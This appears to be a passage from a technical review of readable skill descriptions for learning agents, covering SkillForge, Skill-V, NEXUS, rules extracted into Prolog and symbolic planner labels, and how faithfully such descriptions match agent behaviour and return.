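In *SkillForge*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train an agent that is itself a language model. It reads a description of its surroundings and writes its next action, such as "open microwave 1". They tested it on household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, on a simulated online shop called WebShop, and on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate apps such as a calendar or a music player.

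A skill in SkillForge is a short text with a title, an intent, a principle and a line on when to apply it. It also has a category, which helps the program find it, and a status. One skill from ALFWorld, in paraphrase:

- **Title:** Open Then Heat
- **When to apply:** the agent is on its way to the microwave and is holding the object it has to heat.
- **Principle:** on arrival, open the door, put the object inside and heat it before leaving.

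A second, larger language model, called the teacher, writes these texts. First, a language model condenses each attempt into its key steps. If the teacher has both successful and failed attempts, it compares them. Otherwise, it looks for strategies in the successful attempts or recurring mistakes in the failed ones. It adds new skills every five training steps, and a program removes near-duplicates.

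At the start of a task, the agent sees the titles of up to twelve skills, each with a one-line description. It can call one by writing its title between special tags after its normal action. The skill's full text then appears with the next observation. Because the call is part of the agent's output, reinforcement learning strengthens calls that occur in successful attempts, just as it strengthens useful actions.

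In the published example, the agent has to heat a tomato and put it in the bin. It takes a tomato from the fridge, heads for the microwave and calls Open Then Heat. It opens the microwave and heats the tomato, without a separate action to put it inside. The task still succeeds, presumably because the simulator treats heating as a single action. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026), an overview of such systems, warns that an agent may follow written guidance fully or partly, reinterpret it, or extend it too far. The omission in this example shows that the skill's text is not a record of what the agent does.

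### How SkillForge checks and revises a skill

SkillForge tracks how often the agent succeeds after calling each skill. If r is 1 for a successful task and 0 for a failed one, the estimated success rate p changes with every use:

p ← 0.1r + 0.9p

Recent uses therefore count for more. The program combines p with the number of uses, n, to decide which skills to review:

score = (1 − p) × (1 − 0.5^(n/20))

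A skill with a 40% success rate scores about 0.10 after five uses but about 0.53 after 60. The formula therefore gives priority to skills that have performed poorly across many uses over those whose poor results may be due to chance.

A language model then reads some of the attempts in which the agent called the skill. It judges whether the skill caused the outcome, was incidental or did harm, then decides whether to keep or revise the text. One skill for AppWorld, Authenticate Before Acting, originally advised the agent to get a valid login token before using protected functions. After failures with missing or misused tokens, the revised versions added an instruction to check credentials and described more precisely when the advice applies.

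SkillForge doesn't seem to remove skills. The definition of a skill includes the status "deprecated", but the reviewer can only keep or revise a skill, and the published training procedure has no removal step. During training, the collection grew from 44 skills to 90 in ALFWorld and to 86 in AppWorld.

The success rate is also weak evidence about an individual skill, because r refers to the whole task. The agent might follow good advice about the microwave and then fail to find the bin. In WebShop, a skill called Fallback to Best Match applies when no product in the search results fits the request. Those are probably the harder requests, so the skill could have a low success rate even if it helps every time. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) also argues that, across this whole group of methods, rewards for completed tasks can't separate the quality of the skills from the agent's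 ability. The reviewer's judgement about causes may help, but it is another language model's opinion about a recording, not an experiment.

### Results with SkillForge

The main comparison uses Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, as the agent. The underlying training method is GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. *SkillRL* (2026), SkillForge's predecessor, also collects written skills but puts their full text in the prompt, so nobody can see which ones the agent uses.

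| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without skills | 77.6% | 66.1% | 17.9% |
| SkillRL | 89.9% | 72.7% | 19.0% |
| SkillForge | 93.6% | 83.0% | 23.8% |

Yang and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed, using a different small model, Qwen3-4B. The full version solved 87.9% of the ALFWorld tasks. Without the success tracking it solved 83.6%, without the reviews 82.1%, and without any skills 79.3%. When the agent had skills but couldn't call them explicitly, it solved 77.9%, slightly fewer than with no skills. The percentages fit a test set of 140 tasks, so the last difference would be only two tasks. The result still suggests that having good advice in the prompt is not enough.

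The benefits don't depend entirely on a stronger teacher. With Qwen3-4B as its own teacher, the agent still solved 85.0%.

### What connects the text to the behaviour

In SCALAR, the operator influences the policy only during training, through the reward. If someone deleted the operator afterward, the planner could no longer use the skill, but the network would choose the same actions in the same states. The operator's description of the policy can be wrong, even though it helped shape the policy.

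In SkillForge, the agent reads the text of its skills while it acts, so editing a skill can change its behaviour immediately, without retraining. This would make the agent much easier for a person to correct, provided that what the text says affects what the agent does.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* with four other systems that store an agent's experience. They corrupted the stored texts, replaced them with irrelevant ones, or filled the space with meaningless characters. The agents reacted strongly to changes in complete recordings of earlier attempts, but usually very little to changes in short written lessons, which are the closest counterpart to SkillForge's skills. In one system that stored only written lessons, removing them made the agent worse on all four types of web task, but replacing their content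 with nonsense made little difference and sometimes helped slightly. So an agent can do better with a lesson in its prompt without using the lesson's content.

These results may not carry over to SkillForge, because Zhao and colleagues used language models that received no further training, whereas SkillForge's agent is rewarded during training for choosing well which skills to read. Yang and colleagues report some indirect evidence that the content of the skills matters. They gave skills collected by the small model to a larger one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, without training it on them. It solved 27.9% of the ALFWorld tasks with the initial collection and 32.9% with the one from training step 80, compared with 26.4% without skills. Both collections have the same format, so the improvement from the first to the second probably comes from their content. However, it amounts to only seven of the 140 tasks.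 A more direct test would be to swap the texts of two skills after training and see whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly, but Yang and colleagues didn't try this.

### Which effects a program can check

SCALAR's operators contain effects, but its success function checks only the ones that should become true, such as having an iron pickaxe. Zabounidis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test what the skill uses up. An agent that wasted wood while making the pickaxe would still pass. Training discourages this waste only if a later skill needs the wood, because the skills are trained in sequence and the waste then lowers the later rewards.

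Even the tested effect can differ from the intended one. GPT-5 describes the effect of a gathering skill as a gain of n items, but its instructions for the success function are to check whether the agent *has* at least n. If the agent starts with five wood and is supposed to collect five more, it passes without doing anything, unless the planner sets n to ten. SCALAR's program tests the generated code for syntax and logical consistency before training, but Zabounidis and colleagues don't report how often the code failed to match the operator. The game itself registers when the agent gets a diamond, so an error that prevented this would show up in the results, but an error in a side effect that the diamond doesn't depend on could easily go unnoticed.

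SkillForge's skills have no field for effects. A reader can infer from Open Then Heat that the tomato should end up hot, but the program checks only whether the agent completed the whole task. *SkillOps* (2026), a system for maintaining collections of skills, calls a skill's lack of its own check a "validation gap", and by this definition every skill in SkillForge has one. SkillOps also has a step for retiring skills that keep failing. *ContractSkill* (2026), which is for agents that use websites, goes further by attaching a test to each step. For example, after the agent types into a field, a program checks that the field contains the right value.

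In *Skill-V*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026) add such checks to written skills for two of the same environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. Each skill keeps its text but can also receive a list of conditions, including preconditions, required steps and postconditions, that a program tests against the agent's actions and observations. The conditions may be too lenient if an attempt meets them but the task fails, or too strict if an attempt breaks them but the task succeeds. In either case, a language model proposes a revision, and the program accepts it only if the new conditions predict the outcomes of stored attempts at least as well as the old ones.

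Without this last requirement, Skill-V accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made the predictions worse on at least one measure, and the agent solved 75.0% of the ALFWorld tasks. With it, Skill-V accepted only ten revisions and the agent solved 95.3%. That is slightly more than SkillForge's 93.6% with the same base model, though the two papers don't compare their systems directly. Ma and colleagues concede that their checks have the same weakness as SkillForge's success rate, since the outcome of a whole task can't prove that a particular skill caused it. But the checks show whether the agent carried out the steps in the text, which SkillForge never measures.

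### Readable from the start, but easy to believe

These methods are attractive mainly because they produce familiar words with very little manual work. Nobody has to look at blurred pictures to discover what a symbol means, or write an operator for every tool. Using GPT-5 for the SCALAR experiments cost $2.83 in total. That figure doesn't count the work of the people who wrote long instructions that list the kinds of skill to include, explain which items are tools and warn against particular mistakes, or of the game's developers, who had already provided the vocabulary.

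Neither paper tested its descriptions on readers. SCALAR's eight operators for the diamond are few enough for a person to study. SkillForge's 90 skills are each easy to read, but they can overlap or contradict one another, and a reader doesn't know which ones the agent will call.

A reader who knows *Minecraft* would expect an iron pickaxe to take three iron, and would probably have approved GPT-5's first operator without checking it. GPT-5 also took the number from *Minecraft*, so the reader's agreement would not have been evidence that the number was right. A wrong number in a description learned from data is more likely to look odd to the reader.

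SCALAR's rollouts corrected this mistake because only a quantity was wrong. Craftax resembles games in GPT-5's training data, and the model's first description had the general structure right, with wood leading to tools and tools leading to mining. Zabounidis and colleagues leave open whether their method could repair a description with the wrong structure, for example in a game where tools make mining harder.

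## Measuring what a readable description leaves out

Every description in these cases leaves something out, and shorter ones usually leave out more. An invented example shows the trade-offs among soundness, coverage and length.

### Three descriptions of one skill

Suppose that a tester sets up 100 different positions in the grid game, all with the key on the floor, and runs "fetch the key" once from each. The skill succeeds in 80 of them. The tester then compares three descriptions of when it works:

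- **A (one condition):** the monster isn't next to the key.
- **B (two conditions):** the monster isn't next to the key, and the agent is closer to the key than the monster is.
- **C (two operators, five conditions):** the operator from B, plus a second one that applies if the monster is in the top row, the agent is in a lower row, and the two aren't next to each other.

| Description | States covered | Successes among them | Soundness | Coverage | Chance that five such skills in a row succeed |
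|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 76 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| B | 60 | 59 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| C | 74 | 73 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

For A, soundness is 76/85 and coverage is 76/80. The last column is soundness to the fifth power, which assumes a plan of five skills with equally sound descriptions and independent failures.

B has only one more condition for the reader to remember than A, yet it raises the plan's chance of success from 57% to 92%, because small risks of failure add up over five skills. The drawback is that B excludes 17 of the 76 working states that A covered.

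C brings back 14 of those states but needs a second operator and three more conditions. It hardly changes a plan's chance of success, but it lets the planner find more plans. For a sequence of five skills that would each work from the state the agent is in at that step, the chance that B covers all five states is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. With C, the chance is 63%.

Real failures are rarely independent. For example, a monster that nearly caught the agent at the key will still be close by when the agent sets off for the door. A hundred attempts are also too few to distinguish B from C on soundness. Getting 59 successes in 60 is compatible with a true soundness from about 91% to nearly 100%, which over five skills means a chance of success between 63% and almost 99%.

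### Counting rules and checks

The simplest way to measure a description's size is to count its conditions. Another way is to count the conditions someone has to check before reaching a decision. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures for NEXUS, an agent in which readable rules choose among neural skills.

One of their test games is *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and has to surface before it runs out of oxygen. NEXUS has three skills for this game, each with its own network and its own reward. GPT-4o drafted the rewards and the rules from the game's manual, and the researchers then adjusted them by hand. At every step, the agent goes through these rules in order:

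1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue the diver.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The rule size is four rules with four conditions in total. The second measure, average decision path length, is the number of checks averaged over all paths through the rules. If oxygen is low, one check is enough. Reaching the second rule's decision takes three checks, and the last two decisions take four each, so the average is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.

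Emunds and colleagues compare this with NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose the joystick actions directly. For example, one rule moves the submarine up if it is deeper than a visible diver nearby. They also measure a second version of NEXUS, in which the rules only determine which skills are permitted and a neural network chooses among those:

| System | What the rules determine | Rules | Conditions | Checks per decision |
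|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | The joystick action | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS with fixed rules | The skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS with a learned choice | Which skills are permitted | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The figure of 23.56 is uncertain because it assumes that someone reads NUDGE's rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies. The printed list has one rule for dodging an enemy by moving up and another for dodging it by moving down, with identical conditions. Someone reading the rules in order would never use the second one, so NUDGE must choose between them in some other way.

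The average also weights every path equally, although an agent uses some paths more often than others. In the version with a learned choice, the submarine spent only 7% of its steps surfacing.

### What the smaller numbers hide

The counts for NEXUS cover only the rules that choose skills. NUDGE's 46 conditions determine individual movements, whereas NEXUS leaves those to neural networks that nobody can read, so part of the reduction comes from describing less of the agent. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to explain only why the agent selects a skill and what they trained the skill to achieve, not how the agent carries it out.

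The version of NEXUS with a learned choice has the lowest numbers in the table, but its behaviour is harder to predict from its rules. When a diver is available and oxygen is plentiful, the rules permit both rescuing and fighting. The submarine went for divers in only about 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it. It surfaced in about 70% of the steps where the rules permitted surfacing. In the rest, it did something else despite being low on oxygen or having collected all the divers.

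The part of the decision that the description leaves out also affects the score. When the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random one among the permitted skills, performance dropped noticeably in both *Seaquest* and *Kangaroo*, another Atari game.

Predicates can hide complexity in the same way. "An enemy is close" counts as one condition, but its meaning depends on a distance that someone set. Moving detail into the definition of a predicate makes the rules shorter by both measures without making the agent simpler.

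Neither measure involves a reader. Emunds and colleagues argue that three or four conditions fit easily into working memory, but they leave a user study for future work. The closest thing to a user study of such descriptions is still the survey on the Zelda game, in which people who read capabilities answered faster than people who read keystrokes.

### Do the rules make the agent play worse?

The researchers trained six copies of each NEXUS agent and measured progress in the game as well as the score. In *Seaquest*, they counted rescued divers, since the manual gives rescuing them as the goal. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her child, so they measured how much of the level she completed. They then removed all the enemies and other threats without retraining the agents.

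PQN is a network without separate skills, and BlendRL combines rules for individual actions with a network:

| Agent | *Seaquest* score | Divers rescued | Divers rescued, no enemies | *Kangaroo* score | Level completed | Level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47.3% | 40.5% |
| NEXUS with fixed rules | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 83.8% | 52.0% |
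| NEXUS with a learned choice | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 85.6% | 72.1% |
| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110.0% | 101.7% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 101.7% | 118.3% |

(Values above 100% presumably mean that the agent continued into the next level.)

PQN earned most of its points by shooting, and its score fell to zero when there were no enemies. NEXUS with fixed rules rescued more than three times as many divers as before. A reader could have predicted this change from the four rules, because without enemies the second rule never applies, so the submarine goes for any available diver unless it has to surface. The version with a learned choice improved much less, probably because its network still tended to choose fighting.

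NUDGE and BlendRL did better than NEXUS in *Kangaroo*, both with and without threats. BlendRL also rescued more divers than NEXUS in *Seaquest*, although its results varied widely between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute the two systems' success in the simplified games largely to detailed handwritten logic, which takes more work to produce. They compared rule sizes only for *Seaquest*, so their figures don't show how much longer NUDGE's more successful *Kangaroo* rules are.

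All the agents also received the objects' positions directly. After training, the researchers made 10% of the detections fail and added noise to the positions, and every method they tested then did significantly worse in *Seaquest*. As with SkillWrapper's sponge, readable rules don't help much if the program evaluates their conditions incorrectly.

### Turning a trained network into rules

The rules in NEXUS are part of the agent, so they accurately describe which skills they select or permit. But a description extracted from a trained network may not match what the network does. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) extracts rules from a trained network and writes them in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules.

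In the main test game, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock the door between two rooms and reach a goal on the other side. The game has 16,944 reachable states, few enough for a program to record the network's highest-ranked action in every one. The program then builds a list of rules, favouring those that cover many states and usually match the network. Finally, it tests changes to the list and keeps only those that increase the return.

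One of the finished programs, in English:

1. If there is an open path to the goal, follow it.
2. If the agent is on the key's square, the door is closed and the goal is in the other room, pick up the key.
3. If there is a path to the key, follow it.
4. If the agent is next to the door and has the key, open the door.
5. If there is a path to the door and the agent has the key, follow it.
6. If the agent isn't next to the door, try to pick something up.
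7. Otherwise, move up.

The first five rules are a sensible strategy. The sixth is puzzling, and the printed program has an eighth rule that never takes effect because the seventh applies in every state. The program is also longer than it looks, because predicates such as "there is a path" stand for further code, in this case a search through the grid. With the definitions of all its predicates, which a person chose, the program has 133 lines.

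Unlike an operator, this list specifies the agent's actions but not their results. A reader has to follow the rules step by step to find out whether the agent will end up with the key.

### How much return the copy can lose

If the rules choose a different action from the network in some states, the agent may earn less reward. Garrido-Merchán proves a limit on the loss. Let J be the expected return, R the largest reward or penalty in a single step and γ the discount. Let ε be the share of time that the network spends in states where the rules disagree with its preferred action, with later steps counting for less. Then

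J(network) − J(rules) ≤ 2Rε / (1 − γ)²

Here "network" means an agent that always takes the network's preferred action. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors can occur throughout the game, and the other because a single wrong action can in the worst case affect all future rewards.

In the test game, R and γ are both 0.99. If the rules disagree with the network 5% of the time, the formula allows a loss of up to 990. But the best possible return is only about 0.81, so this guarantee is useless.

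A tighter limit takes into account what each disagreement really costs. Let A(s) be the gain from taking the network's action once in state s and following the rules from then on. The exact difference is

J(network) − J(rules) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ d(s) A(s)

The sum covers the states where the two disagree, and d(s) is the share of time the network spends in state s. Replacing each A(s) with its absolute value gives an upper limit on the size of the difference. For the well-trained networks, this limit was about 0.073, the same as the actual difference. It was typically about 13,700 times smaller than the first limit.

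In these runs, however, the difference favoured the rules. Wherever they disagreed with the network, their action was at least as good. The tighter limit also requires a complete model of the game, and anyone who has one can calculate both returns directly. The formula is more useful for finding the disagreements that matter. A different but equally short route to the key does not lower the return, but walking away from the key can lower it a lot.

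With well-trained networks, six rules were enough to reach the best possible return in all 15 runs. With networks that had stopped training early, the first programs copied from them had a typical return of about 0.60. After at most two changes, 14 of the 15 programs reached the best possible return, and the other came very close.

In a small additional test, Claude, a language model, examined three of the faulty programs and suggested four changes. All four raised the return, and together they brought all three programs to the optimum. The automatic search needed between 57 and 98 evaluations per program to reach it. As in SCALAR, a language model proposed content that was accepted only if it passed a separate test, but here the test was an exact calculation.

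### Where decision trees do better

A decision tree is another readable way to write down a policy. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the last answer, and ends at a leaf that gives the action. Garrido-Merchán compared both forms on a similar key-and-door task from MiniGrid. The rules and trees copied networks trained on an 8-by-8 grid, and the test then moved them to other sizes without changes:

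| Policy | Vocabulary | Typical size | Return on 8×8 | Return on 6×6 | Return on 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 12,038 parameters | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Prolog rules | Relations | 9 rules | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.988 |
| Decision tree | Relations | 17 leaves | 0.968 | 0.948 | 0.968 |
| Decision tree | Coordinates | 359 leaves | 0.612 | 0 | 0 |

The choice between relations, such as "the agent is facing the key", and coordinates, which lead to questions such as "is the agent in column 5 or higher?", mattered far more than the choice between rules and trees. Rules and trees were both short and worked on every grid when they used relations, but with coordinates the tree was about 20 times larger and failed completely whenever the grid changed size.

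Two kinds of tree did better than the rules on two control tasks without objects or relations. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and observes four numbers, such as the pole's angle. The trees scored 76 to 79 points more than the rules, and the network scored about 490. In Acrobot, the agent swings up a two-part arm, and the trees scored 14 to 15 points more than the rules. The paper classifies the Acrobot result as a match, but the trees were ahead in all 15 runs of both tasks.

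According to Garrido-Merchán, one reason is that a tree can state a condition once for many leaves, while a list has to repeat it in every rule that uses it.

Rules for these tasks compare each number with a set of thresholds. More thresholds allow a closer copy but need more rules. In CartPole, the list grew from nine rules with two intervals per number to about 120 with 12. The theory behind this is discouraging for larger problems. Suppose that the network switches between two actions along a slanted boundary. Halving the disagreement then takes twice as many intervals per number, and the number of regions along the boundary grows by a factor of 2^(d−1), where d is how many numbers the agent observes. That is eight times as many regions for CartPole, but 128 times as many for a task with eight numbers. (The actual lists grew more slowly than this worst case.)

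### Do readable labels help a planner?

A description can also be useful to the agent's own planner. Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, compare readable labels with codes that a network learns for itself. A simulated robot arm rearranges six blocks on a table. Neural policies, trained on 120,000 scripted demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, generate the movements for a complete skill. The planner can select a skill in four ways:

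- **Symbolic label:** a name such as "stack", with the block and its target. People supplied the labels, along with their preconditions and effects.
- **Object-centred code:** a learned code for which block moves, where it goes and roughly where it ends up.
- **General code:** one of 625 learned values that summarize how the scene changes. The same value can stand for different skills in different scenes.
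- **Compressed seed:** a compact version of the random numbers from which the policy generates its movement.

For each option, a separate network called a world model predicts the results of possible skill sequences. The planner picks the sequence whose predicted result comes closest to the goal, runs the first skill in that sequence, and then plans again.

| Option | The skill does what was selected | Tasks solved that need one skill | Longer tasks |
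|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic label | 98% | At least 93% | 93–96% with up to six skills |
| Object-centred code | 92% | 92% | Half to three quarters of the label's success rate with two to five skills |
| General code | 90% | 79% | 5% with six skills |
| Compressed seed | 30% (any valid skill) | 8% | None |

The second column, which resembles soundness, doesn't explain the results for longer tasks. If a skill works 90% of the time, six in a row should succeed about 53% of the time, even without the five spare turns the planner had to correct mistakes. But the general code solved only 5% of these tasks. Prediction was a larger problem. The world model ranked an action with the right effect first in 98% of cases for the labels, but in only about 60% for either code.

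Matoses Gimenez and colleagues then kept the labels but removed the handwritten preconditions and effects. The success rate fell by 10 to 47 percentage points, and most of the labels' advantage over the object-centred code disappeared. Much of the benefit had therefore come from knowing when each skill applies and what it changes. Removing the object-centred code's learned substitute for preconditions lowered its success rate by only 2 to 13 points.

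Preconditions alone don't tell the robot which skill to choose. When it picked valid labels at random, it solved no tasks at all.

With more than six skills, even the labels became less reliable, and with more than 12, almost every attempt failed. An exact search using the same preconditions and effects had found the shortest solution to every test task, including those with 14 skills, so the descriptions did not cause the failures. The planner in the experiment ranked unfinished plans by their distance from the goal, so it often discarded plans that first moved a block out of the way.

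The researchers didn't test whether people could understand the codes. Someone could probably translate an object-centred code into a phrase such as "move the red block onto the blue one". A fixed dictionary for the general code would be much less useful, because each value's meaning depends on the scene.

### Outcomes, actions and return

A description can match an agent in three ways. Fidelity to outcomes, measured by soundness and coverage, means a skill ends as described. Fidelity to action choices means the description predicts what the agent will do next. Fidelity to return means an agent following the description would earn as much reward as the original. A high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the others.

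The nine-rule program for CartPole matches the network's action in about 90% of test states, but it scores about 210 points to the network's 490. The rules push the cart the way the pole is tipping, which is roughly what the network does, but small errors accumulate over the hundreds of steps the pole has to stay up.

The gap is even wider in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. As the rules became more detailed, they matched the network more often, but the spacecraft still crashed almost every time. Garrido-Merchán had measured agreement in states that the network visits, but the rules' mistakes led to states that it rarely or never reached. A second method ran the rules, recorded what the network would have done in the states they reached, and learned new rules from those records. The most detailed version of the new rules scored 155, compared with 221 for the network.

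A copy can also earn a high return without matching its network closely. In the two-room game, the improved copies of the undertrained networks matched their network's preferred action only about 71% of the time, but nearly all of them earned the best possible return. These copies are good replacements for the networks, but they describe them poorly, since a reader who used one to predict its network's next action would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

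Preconditions and effects describe outcomes. They can include random outcomes, though this makes the operators longer, but they leave out the agent's route, which can affect its return. In the two-room game, the agent loses 0.01 for every step, so one that wanders before picking up the key gets a lower return than one that goes straight to it, even though the same operator for fetching the key could be sound for both.

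Predicting which skill the agent will choose requires an additional rule, like those in NEXUS, or a record of the agent's choices. Predicting return requires adding rewards or costs to the operators, as in SORL and the Treasure Game.

The kind of fidelity that matters depends on what the description is for. A developer who wants to replace a network with readable rules can accept a program that matches only 71% of the network's actions if the program's return is high, but a safety inspector needs a closer match to predict what the original network will do.
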